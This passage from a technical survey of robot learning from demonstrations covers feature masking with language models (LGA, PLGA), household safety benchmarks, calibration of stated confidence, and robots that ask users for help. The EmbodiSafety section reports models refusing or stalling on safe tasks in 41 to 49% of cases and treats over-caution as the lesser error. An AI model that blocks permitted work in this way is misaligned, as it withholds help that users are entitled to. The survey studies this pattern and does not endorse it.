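A hundred times as many demonstrations in the same proportions would give the same formula and the same 10 cm detour. If the proportions change so that a share $q$ of the demonstrations include the laptop, the best single detour is $20q$ cm. With $q = 0.9$, the robot goes 18 cm to the side and clears the laptop, but it also does this when the table is empty. The average squared error is $400q(1-q)$, which is zero only if the user always takes the detour or never does.

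A diffusion policy can represent several paths for one scene, so it needn't average them. It would choose each demonstrated path about half the time, and would therefore carry the can straight over the laptop in about half of the scenes that have one. If the laptop's charger were still visible and always lay next to the laptop, either policy could use the charger as a cue, much as the earlier learner relied on a bowl after the mask hid the pan.

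PLGA's simulated tests have the same structure. Each dataset has 10 demonstrations with the relevant feature and 10 without it. For example, the arm sweeps food around the stove if the stove is hot and across it otherwise. Training minimizes squared error, so a policy whose input omits the stove should steer the arm somewhere between the two paths.

### Why the two errors have different costs

The detour example can also show how a wrong exclusion compares with a wrong inclusion. Suppose the user's hand is unsteady, so the detours vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 5$ cm, and the learner fits a linear model by least squares. With the correct mask, it has to estimate two numbers, which are the detour without the laptop and the extra detour with it. Ten surplus features add ten more numbers. As long as no feature duplicates the others, the average squared error from estimating $k$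 numbers with $N$ demonstrations is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 k}{N}$$

With the laptop hidden, the learner estimates only one number, but its average squared error is $100 + 25/N$. The 100 comes from being 10 cm off in both kinds of scene. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) in centimetres.

| Demonstrations | Correct mask | Ten surplus features | Laptop hidden |
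|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10.0 |

A learner given surplus features needs six times as many demonstrations to do as well as one given the correct mask. If the laptop is hidden from the learner, the error never falls below 10 cm.

Wrong inclusions do more harm when a surplus feature always accompanies a relevant one, as in the earlier example of an apple that always lay next to the laptop. The user could solve this by recording a few scenes with only the apple, but no recording can make up for a laptop that the mask always hides. (An invariance penalty would remove the limit if it wasn't too strong, because it leaves the laptop in the input.)

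The difference in costs means that a selector should keep some features even if they probably don't matter. Let $p$ be the probability that the user needs a feature, $C_{ex}$ the cost of wrongly excluding it and $C_{in}$ the cost of wrongly including it. Keeping the feature has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{C_{in}}{C_{in} + C_{ex}}$$

If wrongly excluding a feature is ten times as harmful as wrongly including one, the threshold for keeping a feature is a 1/11 chance, or about 9%, that it matters. A laptop that matters to 30% of users would then stay in the mask. LGA chooses the most probable answer, which amounts to a threshold of 50%.

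### Success in a tidy scene

The user may not find out about the missing feature until the robot damages something, because people tend to clear the table before they test a new robot. On a clear table the can reaches the bin, and the only sign of a problem is a slight curve in its path. If the user also recorded all the demonstrations on a clear table, the path is straight and nothing looks wrong.

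Random testing may not reveal the problem. If the laptop is on the table one day in twenty, the chance that 20 tests on random days all miss it is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. A developer might notice that the training error stays high, but a user sees only a robot that seems to work.

Researchers can miss the problem in the same way if they measure only whether the robot completes the task. IS-Bench, a benchmark by Lu and colleagues, measures task completion and safety separately in 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 hazards. A vision-language model plans the robot's actions from images of the scene, and the simulator checks whether the robot deals with each hazard at the right time. The table gives results from June 2025, in percent, for models that received only a general reminder to consider possible hazards.

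| Model | Completed the task | Completed it safely | Precautions taken before a risky step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 33.8 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 | 42.5 | 30.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 | 38.8 | 23.5 |

In more than half of the tasks GPT-4o completed, the robot did something unsafe, but the tasks would have counted as successes if judged only on completion. The models were much better at dealing with hazards after a risky step, such as a stove left on, than at taking precautions before one, such as moving a bottle of oil off the stove before turning on the burner. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 90.5% of the hazards that could be dealt with afterward. The precautions are the most relevant to feature selection, because a selector also has to notice the oil before anything happens.

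### How well models notice unstated hazards

IS-Bench also shows that the models' main weakness was in detecting hazards, and that they could usually deal with a hazard once it was pointed out. When the prompt listed the exact safety conditions, GPT-4o met 91.2% of those that applied and Gemini 2.5 Pro met 92.2%.

Asking the models to list the risks before planning helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro then took 62.9% of the necessary precautions, about twice as many as before. But GPT-4o's task completion rate fell from 81.3% to 53.8%. This drop may matter less for feature selection, because a selector that overestimates risks only keeps extra features.

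The ASIMOV benchmarks test the underlying knowledge more directly. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* introduced the first version in March 2025. For ASIMOV-2.0, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues turned hospital injury reports into short scenarios, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth (*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, 2025). GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely injury from four options with an average accuracy of 92.3%. With videos, accuracy was 40% lower for GPT-5 and 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1, and the drop was smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

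The high score for text probably overstates how well a feature selector would detect dangers. Asking which injury is most likely reveals that someone could get hurt, whereas the instruction "throw away the can" contains no such hint. The written scenario also omits most of what a camera would capture, so the dangerous detail is easy to find.

Another part of ASIMOV-2.0 shows that stating a constraint doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it. The models were given rules, such as a limit on how much weight the robot can lift, and had to point to the objects in an image that the robot could handle. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of the responses broke a rule. Jindal and colleagues found that models generally made fewer of these errors when they reasoned more before answering. A user who does say "avoid electronics" may therefore still get a mask that leaves out the laptop.

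The most recent results come from *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). A model gets an instruction and either one image or a sequence of images, and has to decide whether to proceed, refuse, ask a question or proceed with safeguards. In sequences, it can also try to recover from a failure or call a person. An answer is fully correct only if the model chooses the right response, identifies the risk and proposes a workable next step. Claude Opus 5.5 got 56.1% of the single images and 61.5% of the sequences fully correct, and GPT-6 Astra got 55.8% and 57.2%.

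On single images that required a response other than proceeding normally, Claude Opus 5.5 proceeded anyway in 4.6% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 6.5%. The models were much more likely to be too cautious. When the task was safe as it stood, Claude Opus 5.5 failed to proceed normally in 49.2% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 41.7%. If the same caution carried over to feature selection, the models would mostly include features the robot should ignore, which is a less serious error than discarding features it needs.

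The results are less encouraging for legitimate tasks that need safeguards nobody mentioned, which are the closest match to the can and the laptop. In the sequences, Claude Opus 5.5 chose the wrong response in 30.9% of these tasks. When it chose correctly, it misidentified the risk in 7.1% of cases, and when it got both right, its handling was inadequate in 20.2%. The share it got fully right was therefore

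$$0.691 \times 0.929 \times 0.798 \approx 0.51$$

The same calculation gives 48% for GPT-6 Astra and 64% for the older GPT-5.5, so newer models aren't always better at this. The scoring is also lenient. An answer passes if it covers at least half of the safeguards on the reference list, but a mask that hides one of two hazards can still cause an accident.

These benchmarks all score plans or answers instead of relevance masks, and a model may behave differently when it has to go through a list of objects. EmbodiSafety also uses generated videos and GPT-5 as the judge, although GPT-5 agreed with human experts on more than 90% of a sample. The results are good evidence that models often fail to handle unstated hazards, but they don't show how often LGA would hide a laptop.

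### What stronger models and fuller descriptions can fix

There is some evidence that this problem will mostly disappear as models improve. Claude Opus 5.5 got 56.1% of EmbodiSafety's single images fully right, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro got 40.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed even fewer dangers (1.2%), but it also restricted 75.4% of the harmless tasks. The newer model is better mainly because it can tell more harmless scenes from dangerous ones. A selector needs the same ability in order to keep the laptop and still discard the apple.

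Accurate scene descriptions also help. In IS-Bench, marking the visible objects with boxes raised the share of hazards that models identified before planning by an average of 13.5 percentage points. Captions that the models wrote themselves didn't help, and they made things worse for most models. This is a concern for LGA on a real robot, because GPT-4 has only captions to work from. An exact description of the starting scene did improve safety. But a description that mentions a stain on the plate has already selected much of what matters, and Lu and colleagues suspect that the exact description gave away the answers.

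A record of past events can reveal some facts that the current image doesn't show. In EmbodiSafety's sequences, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 57.4% to 43.1% when it was given only the latest image. A robot that remembers the pan on the stove can treat it as hot, but if someone took the pan off before the robot entered the kitchen, the robot needs a heat sensor or a warning from a person. Even a stronger model can't express relations and motions, such as the direction of a blade, in a list of object types. They need a different output format, such as the feature functions that GPT-4o writes for ALGAE.

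The benchmarks provide almost no evidence about personal preferences and household conventions, partly because of how researchers build them. Jindal and colleagues removed scenarios on which their human raters disagreed too much. Cui and colleagues needed a single reference answer for each task and rejected images in which a key object was hidden. These choices are reasonable for a safety test, but they exclude cases in which users want different things or the relevant fact is out of sight, so a model could get a perfect score without knowing, for example, which mug is the user's favourite.

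A better model can't solve this if its only inputs are the scene and the instruction. Suppose two people have identical kitchens and both say "throw away the can", but only one of them minds if the robot carries it over the laptop. The selector has to give them the same mask. It can keep the laptop for both, but then the other person has to give a few extra demonstrations. Almost everything in a kitchen matters to someone, though, and a selector that kept all of it would hide very little. The system needs information from the user to hide more without hiding what that user cares about.

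## Finding unstated preferences from behaviour and questions

A demonstration can reveal preferences that a request leaves out. If a user usually carries cans straight to the bin but goes around a laptop when one is on the table, the change of path is evidence of a preference. PLGA looks for such changes and prompts GPT-4 to explain them.

### From two demonstrations to a preference

PLGA compares two demonstrations of the same instruction $\ell$, with trajectories $\tau$ and $\tau'$ and starting scenes $s$ and $s'$. It looks for a hidden preference only if

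$$\lVert \tau-\tau'\rVert^2 > \kappa \quad\text{and}\quad \hat f(s,\ell)=\hat f(s',\ell)$$

The first condition means that the user moved differently. The second means that LGA's abstraction $\hat f$ gives the same masked state for both scenes, so nothing in the mask can account for the difference. In the laptop example, both masks show the can and the bin, but one path curves. Peng and colleagues found that a threshold $\kappa$ of 0.2 worked well in their simulator. (Their formula squares the distance and their text doesn't. A squared distance of 0.2 is a distance of about 0.45.)

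GPT-4 then receives a prompt with three lists of features: those in both scenes, those only in the first and those only in the second. The prompt also includes the fact that the user took different trajectories. GPT-4 has to name the preferences that most likely caused this difference and give each a confidence score, with the scores summing to 1. For the laptop, it might give "avoid electronics" 0.7, "avoid fragile objects" 0.2 and "keep the desk clear" 0.1.

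If the scores clearly favour one answer, PLGA uses it. Otherwise, it prompts the user to state the preference in their own words. Either way, GPT-4 selects the features again given this preference, and the policy trains on the new masks, which should now include the laptop.

The prompt doesn't describe how the path changed, so it would be the same if the user had gone towards the laptop. Peng and colleagues list this as a limitation. ALGAE's prompt does contain both paths. The printed prompt for the second selection has no place for the preference, although the query includes it according to the main text. It also repeats LGA's question about "the target object", which, taken literally, leaves out obstacles such as the laptop.

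### When PLGA asks the user

PLGA measures how spread out the scores $p_i$ are by their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 if one preference has all the probability, and it grows as the scores become more even. PLGA accepts the top answer if $H$ is below 1.0, but the paper's text doesn't give a unit for this threshold, so anyone who rebuilds the system has to guess it. For scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80 nats (natural logarithm) or 1.16 bits (base-2 logarithm), so the robot accepts "avoid electronics" if the threshold is in nats and asks the user if it is in bits.

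The choice of unit matters most when GPT-4 offers only two explanations. Their entropy can't exceed 0.69 nats, so a robot that uses nats never asks, even if both explanations score 0.5. In bits, an even split gives an entropy of exactly 1.0 and leads to a question, but scores of 0.51 and 0.49 give an entropy just below the threshold. Bits seem the more sensible reading, although common scientific software uses nats by default.

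In either unit, the entropy doesn't depend on what the robot would do with the answer. Suppose GPT-4 gives "avoid electronics" 0.4, "avoid fragile objects" 0.3 and "avoid valuables" 0.3. The entropy is 1.09 nats or 1.57 bits, both above the threshold of 1.0, so the robot asks, even though all three preferences would keep the laptop in the mask. It would make more sense for the robot to add up the scores of preferences that lead to the same mask and ask only if the masks differ. The threshold should also be lower when a mistake could ruin a laptop than when it would only make the robot go around a shirt.

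Peng and colleagues found that entropy was significantly higher for three tasks with personal preferences, such as a favourite food, than for tasks with preferences most people share (p = 0.005). They then used the same results to set the threshold at 1.0, so these results don't show how well that threshold would separate new tasks.

### Nine preferences in the simulator

The first experiment tested whether GPT-4 could infer a preference without asking. In VIMA, the arm had to pick something up, put something down or sweep food or dust, and each task had three versions with different hidden preferences. In one, the user said "Bring me a tomato" and wanted a ripe one. In another, the user wanted the arm to put down a mug, but not on an electronic device. For each version, the researchers trained policies on 20 scripted demonstrations and tested them in five scenes.

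PLGA tended to do better than LGA and the language-conditioned baseline, but the improvement was significant in only four of the nine versions. With only five test scenes, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time would score 60% or lower about a quarter of the time. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some results varied a lot and that more trials may be necessary.

Four significant results out of nine are still unlikely to be luck. If PLGA never helped and the nine tests were independent, four or more would be significant at the 5% level in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The results support the claim that PLGA helps with some preferences, but they don't show that it helps with most.

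The scenes also favoured the method. Half the demonstrations contained the relevant feature, and the target was always in one of three places, so many pairs of scenes had identical masks. A camera almost never gives two identical masks, because objects shift by a few pixels. A real robot would therefore have to compare lists of relevant objects or tolerate small differences between masks.

### Twelve people and their own lists

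The user study covered preferences that GPT-4 has no information about, such as a favourite food, a preferred dish and a type of object to avoid. Twelve people each read six short background stories, for example about having guests for dinner. They stated their preference in a sentence when using PLGA, and corrected GPT-4's list of relevant features when using the human-in-the-loop version of LGA.

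On seven-point scales, participants rated PLGA as less mentally and physically demanding (p < 0.05 for both). The differences were larger for feeling rushed, frustration and effort (p < 0.001 for each). Participants rated their own performance about the same with both methods (p = 0.14). Peng and colleagues say it is unsurprising that people prefer writing a sentence to editing a list.

To test the policies, the researchers used the lists that participants had corrected in the LGA condition as the record of what each participant really wanted. Policies trained with the stated preferences did significantly better than LGA policies without human input. They also did better than policies from the version of PLGA in which GPT-4 guessed the preferences.

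Using people's own lists makes sense, since nobody else knows their favourite food. But the test then measures whether GPT-4 turns a person's sentence into the features that the same person selected by hand. If someone left the laptop out of both the sentence and the list, the policy would still count as correct. The comparison is also uneven, because only one of the methods received information from the people whose lists defined success. It shows that asking people works better than guessing, as expected. Adding the participant's sentence to LGA's instruction would probably have worked about as well.

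The study also left out the new part of PLGA. The procedure that Peng and colleagues describe doesn't have participants demonstrate a task, so the study doesn't show whether the robot would have detected their preferences from their behaviour.

### From a drill to a laptop

A trial with Spot tested the whole process on a physical robot. In the demonstrations, an operator steered the robot straight to a bin when a shirt lay on the floor but steered it around a drill. The test used two new scenes. In one, the robot went around a laptop, which it had never encountered in a demonstration. In the other, it was supposed to walk across a pair of trousers on the floor.

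As in LGA, the language model did the generalising. If GPT-4 explains the detour as "avoid electronics", the drill and the laptop both appear in the mask and the clothes don't. The policy only has to learn to go around a marked object.

The result doesn't show that GPT-4 found the right preference. "Avoid hard objects" and "avoid things that could break" would also separate the drill and the laptop from the clothes. A hardback book on the floor would help tell these explanations apart. Peng and colleagues report that the robot completed both this task and the recycling bin task "consistently", but they don't say how many trials they ran or compare the results with LGA's. As in LGA's trials, most failures came from bad captions.

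### Demonstrations that don't reveal the preference

PLGA can't detect a preference if the hidden feature never varies. If the laptop was on the table in every demonstration, or in none, no pair of scenes differs in that respect. For a laptop that is on the table in a share $q$ of scenes, the chance that $n$ demonstrations include at least one scene with it and one without is

$$1 - q^n - (1-q)^n$$

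With $q = 0.1$, this is 41% for five demonstrations and 88% for twenty. A rare hazard will therefore often go unnoticed unless someone stages it, and a user who knows to stage it could mention it instead.

PLGA produces false alarms when a user's movements are inconsistent. Suppose a user has no hidden preference, but their paths vary sideways with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The difference between two paths then has a standard deviation of about 7 cm. If PLGA flags differences above 10 cm, it will flag about 16% of pairs, or roughly 30 of the 190 pairs in a set of 20 demonstrations. GPT-4 has to explain each flagged pair, and the prompt is worded as if a preference caused the difference. If one scene happened to contain an apple, GPT-4 may answer that the user avoids fruit.

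Averaging would prevent most of these errors. With ten demonstrations in each kind of scene, the difference between the average paths has a standard error of 2.2 cm, so a real detour of 20 cm would be obvious. PLGA instead compares single pairs of demonstrations, although the simulated datasets contained enough to average.

When several features change together, GPT-4 has to use common sense to choose among them, as GPT-4o does in ALGAE. In the simulated tests, a random distractor could appear along with the relevant object, for example a flower with a hot stove. More pairs could show which of the two the user was avoiding. If one pair differs in the stove and the flower, and another in the flower and a mug, the flower is the only difference they share. But each of PLGA's queries describes only one pair, so GPT-4 can't make this comparison. The algorithm also has only one variable for the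 preference, and the paper doesn't explain how to combine several preferences of the same user.

### Whether the model's scores can be trusted

High entropy is a good reason to ask a question only if the scores reflect how likely GPT-4 is to be right. Scores are *calibrated* if, for example, about 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 are correct. GPT-4 writes its scores as text, so they are not guaranteed to be calibrated.

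Recent studies find that language models' stated confidence is informative but often too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions. For example, when they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but their real chance of success was 9.6%. On these lifespan questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.037 for reasoning models and 0.150 for the others.

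Overconfidence makes PLGA ask too rarely. Suppose the real probabilities of three preferences are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 1.03 nats. If GPT-4 assigns them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.80 nats. With a threshold of 1.0 nats, the robot would accept the most likely preference without asking, and would be wrong half of the time.

The evidence is more encouraging for personal preferences. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) included 50 questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A user's favourite mug is a similar kind of fact. The better models usually gave 25% as their confidence, which is the chance of guessing right among four options. If anything, they were slightly underconfident. A model that behaved like this in PLGA would give its candidates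 similar scores, so the robot would ask the user.

However, five of the 15 models did worse over all 200 questions than a program that guesses at random and always states 25% confidence. Small models, which a robot could run on board, may be especially unreliable. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

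Training may improve the scores. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models have a well-calibrated internal estimate of their accuracy, but the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. The stated confidence became much more accurate when it was adjusted to match this estimate. *ConfTuner* (2025) instead trains models to state a confidence that matches how often they are right.

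PLGA has two problems that calibration alone wouldn't solve. First, the scores must sum to 1 over the preferences GPT-4 lists, which leaves no probability for any other preference. Second, a calibrated score describes users in general rather than the particular user. If 70% of the people who take such a detour want to avoid electronics, scores of 0.7 and 0.3 are calibrated, but their entropy is below 1.0 whether measured in bits or nats, so the robot doesn't ask even when the user is among the other 30%.

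### Robots that ask when several options remain

A robot can also set its threshold from data on how often the model is right. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this in a system called KnowNo. A language model proposes four next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". Each option has a letter, and the model's probability for that letter is the option's score.

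The threshold comes from a method called *conformal prediction*. Someone first labels the right option in $N$ example scenarios. For each scenario $x_i$ with right option $y_i$ and score $\hat p(y_i \mid x_i)$, the system computes

$$u_i = 1 - \hat p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

This number is large when the model gave the right option a low score. To be right in a share $1-\alpha$ of new scenarios, the system sorts these numbers and takes the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, called $\hat q$. In a new scenario, it keeps every option with a score of at least $1-\hat q$. The robot acts if only one option remains and asks the user to choose if several do.

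With 400 examples and a target of 85%, $\hat q$ is the 341st smallest number. If it is 0.8, the robot keeps options with a score of at least 0.2. Scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would then lead to a question about the first two, while 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10 would not. The right option passed this threshold in about 85% of the examples, so it should pass equally often in new scenarios of the same kind. (KnowNo uses a slightly stricter threshold, so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the example sets someone might happen to collect.)

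This works even if the model's scores are badly calibrated, but the robot then has to ask more often. Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo in an office kitchen with instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave", when one of two bowls was metal. The Simple Set baseline adds options in order of score until their total score passes a limit. The GPT-3.5 results come from a test without the physical robot.

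| Method | Language model | Right plan | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | PaLM-2L | 87% | 67% |
| Simple Set | PaLM-2L | 87% | 81% |
| KnowNo | GPT-3.5 | 87% | 86% |
| Never asks | PaLM-2L | 62% | 0% |

KnowNo reached its target of 85% with both models, but needed help in most trials. In another test, the robot sorted toy food for a simulated person who had revealed only some of their preferences. It planned correctly in 76% of trials and asked at least one question in 92% of them.

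The guarantee assumes that the user answers correctly and that new scenarios resemble the labelled ones. It also holds only on average, so a household with unusual habits could account for many of the failures. And it doesn't ensure that the robot asks at the right times. In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, each with one clear and one ambiguous version, and tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods on them. Most of the robots either always asked or never did. With GPT-4, KnowNo kept more options for the ambiguous instruction than for the clear one in only 16% of pairs. The tests used older models, so newer ones may do better.

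*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extends KnowNo to robots whose policies may be unable to do what the user wants. Its system, UPS, samples ten possible movements, predicts their outcomes and uses a vision-language model to describe each outcome in words. The model then lists what the user might have meant, with a probability for each meaning, and scores the outcomes under each one. For "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", the list includes the possibility that the user is left-handed. UPS adds up the scores over all the possible meanings, whereas PLGA keeps only the most likely one. If no outcome fits, UPS prompts the person to correct the arm by hand.

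These scores worked better than the probabilities the model gave directly, which were often overconfident. If the model reasoned step by step first, the robot asked nearly every time. In a cup-placing task, UPS needed human help in 6% of time steps, compared with 10% when a person decided when to intervene and 16% when disagreement between several policies triggered the request. But this measure counts a whole question as one time step, which makes questions seem to take very little human effort. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model so that a conformal planner needs to ask for help less often.

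UPS and KnowNo could still miss the laptop. They query the user only when the options differ in words, and "throw away the can" sounds clear. UPS might sample one path over the laptop and one around it, but if both descriptions read "the robot puts the can in the bin", it treats them as the same outcome. The model that writes the descriptions would have to mention the laptop, which requires the same judgement that LGA gets wrong.

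### Asking which changes don't matter

All of these methods try to find out what matters. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, ask the user what doesn't. Their method, DFA, starts from a policy that has already failed. Suppose a robot trained on ceramic and metal mugs crashes when it has to fetch a glass one. The user gives one demonstration of the right behaviour. DFA then looks for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the policy act as the user did:

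$$\min_{\Delta}\; n(\Delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |a_t^{\Delta} - a_t^{h}| < \delta \;\text{ for every step } t$$

Here $n(\Delta)$ is the number of features that the change $\Delta$ alters, $a_t^{\Delta}$ is the policy's action in the altered scene and $a_t^{h}$ is the user's. In this case, the chosen change is to make the mug ceramic. DFA shows the user the robot succeeding with a ceramic mug and asks whether the material should matter. If the user says no, DFA copies the demonstration with the mug in every available material and trains the policy on the copies. If the user thinks of the glass object as a cup and didn't want it, the material matters and DFA makes no copies.

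If a user answers that colour is irrelevant to a task in VIMA, one demonstration can be expanded into a set that covers all 81 colours and textures, so the user doesn't have to give many demonstrations. A feature stays relevant unless the user rules it out, which is the safer default. But DFA needs an image editor that can change one feature at a time, and its search tries every possible change, which would be slow in a cluttered kitchen.

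In a study, 20 participants identified the cause of a failure significantly more often when they could see the altered scene (p < 0.001 in all three simulated environments). They seem to have judged each failure first without the altered scene and then with it, so a second look may explain part of the improvement. A scripted expert supplied the demonstrations, so the study didn't measure how much work giving demonstrations would be for users.

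When the altered feature mattered, participants recognised this 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, a real robot would have learned to ignore a feature the task depended on. These tasks stated the requirement openly, for example "go to the blue object", so the figure doesn't measure how well people judge preferences they have never put into words.

In the DFA paper's pilot study, none of five people could identify the relevant features better than chance without seeing an altered scene. Yet Peng and colleagues cite that paper to justify PLGA's use of people's own lists as the ground truth. The pilot asked people to work out why a policy had failed, which is harder than saying what they want, but the paper is still weak support for the assumption that people can list every feature they care about.

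### How much work each method gives the user

| Method | Before the robot starts work | While it works |
|---|---|---|
| LGA with a human check | Correct a list of features for each instruction | Nothing |
| PLGA | Demonstrate with and without the hidden feature, and sometimes state a preference | Nothing |
| KnowNo | Label 400 scenarios | Choose whenever several options remain |
| UPS | Label 80 scenarios | Answer questions and sometimes correct the arm |
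| DFA | Nothing | After a failure, give a demonstration and judge the likely cause |

ALGAE and Masked IRL's clarification step need only demonstrations, because the language model does the comparing.

Labelling KnowNo's 400 scenarios took about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones. A manufacturer could do this once for many homes, but the guarantee would then apply to the average home. Ren and colleagues suggest that the robot could collect the examples with its own user instead. This would make the guarantee more personal, but it would take an afternoon's work.

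A robot that does five tasks a day and asks a question in 67% of them interrupts its user more than three times a day. KnowNo uses each answer only to choose the next step, whereas PLGA trains its policy on the answer, so the user doesn't have to repeat it. If KnowNo remembered the user's answers, it would ask fewer questions over time, although a preference from one situation may not apply in another.

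DFA needs no preparation, but the robot has to fail first. This is acceptable if it picks up the wrong mug, but not if it spills a drink on a laptop. A simulator could let the robot fail safely, but only if someone anticipated the problem and included a laptop. It may be easier for the robot to ask about specific objects before it starts, such as whether it may carry the can over the laptop, because people can answer that even if they would never have thought to mention it.
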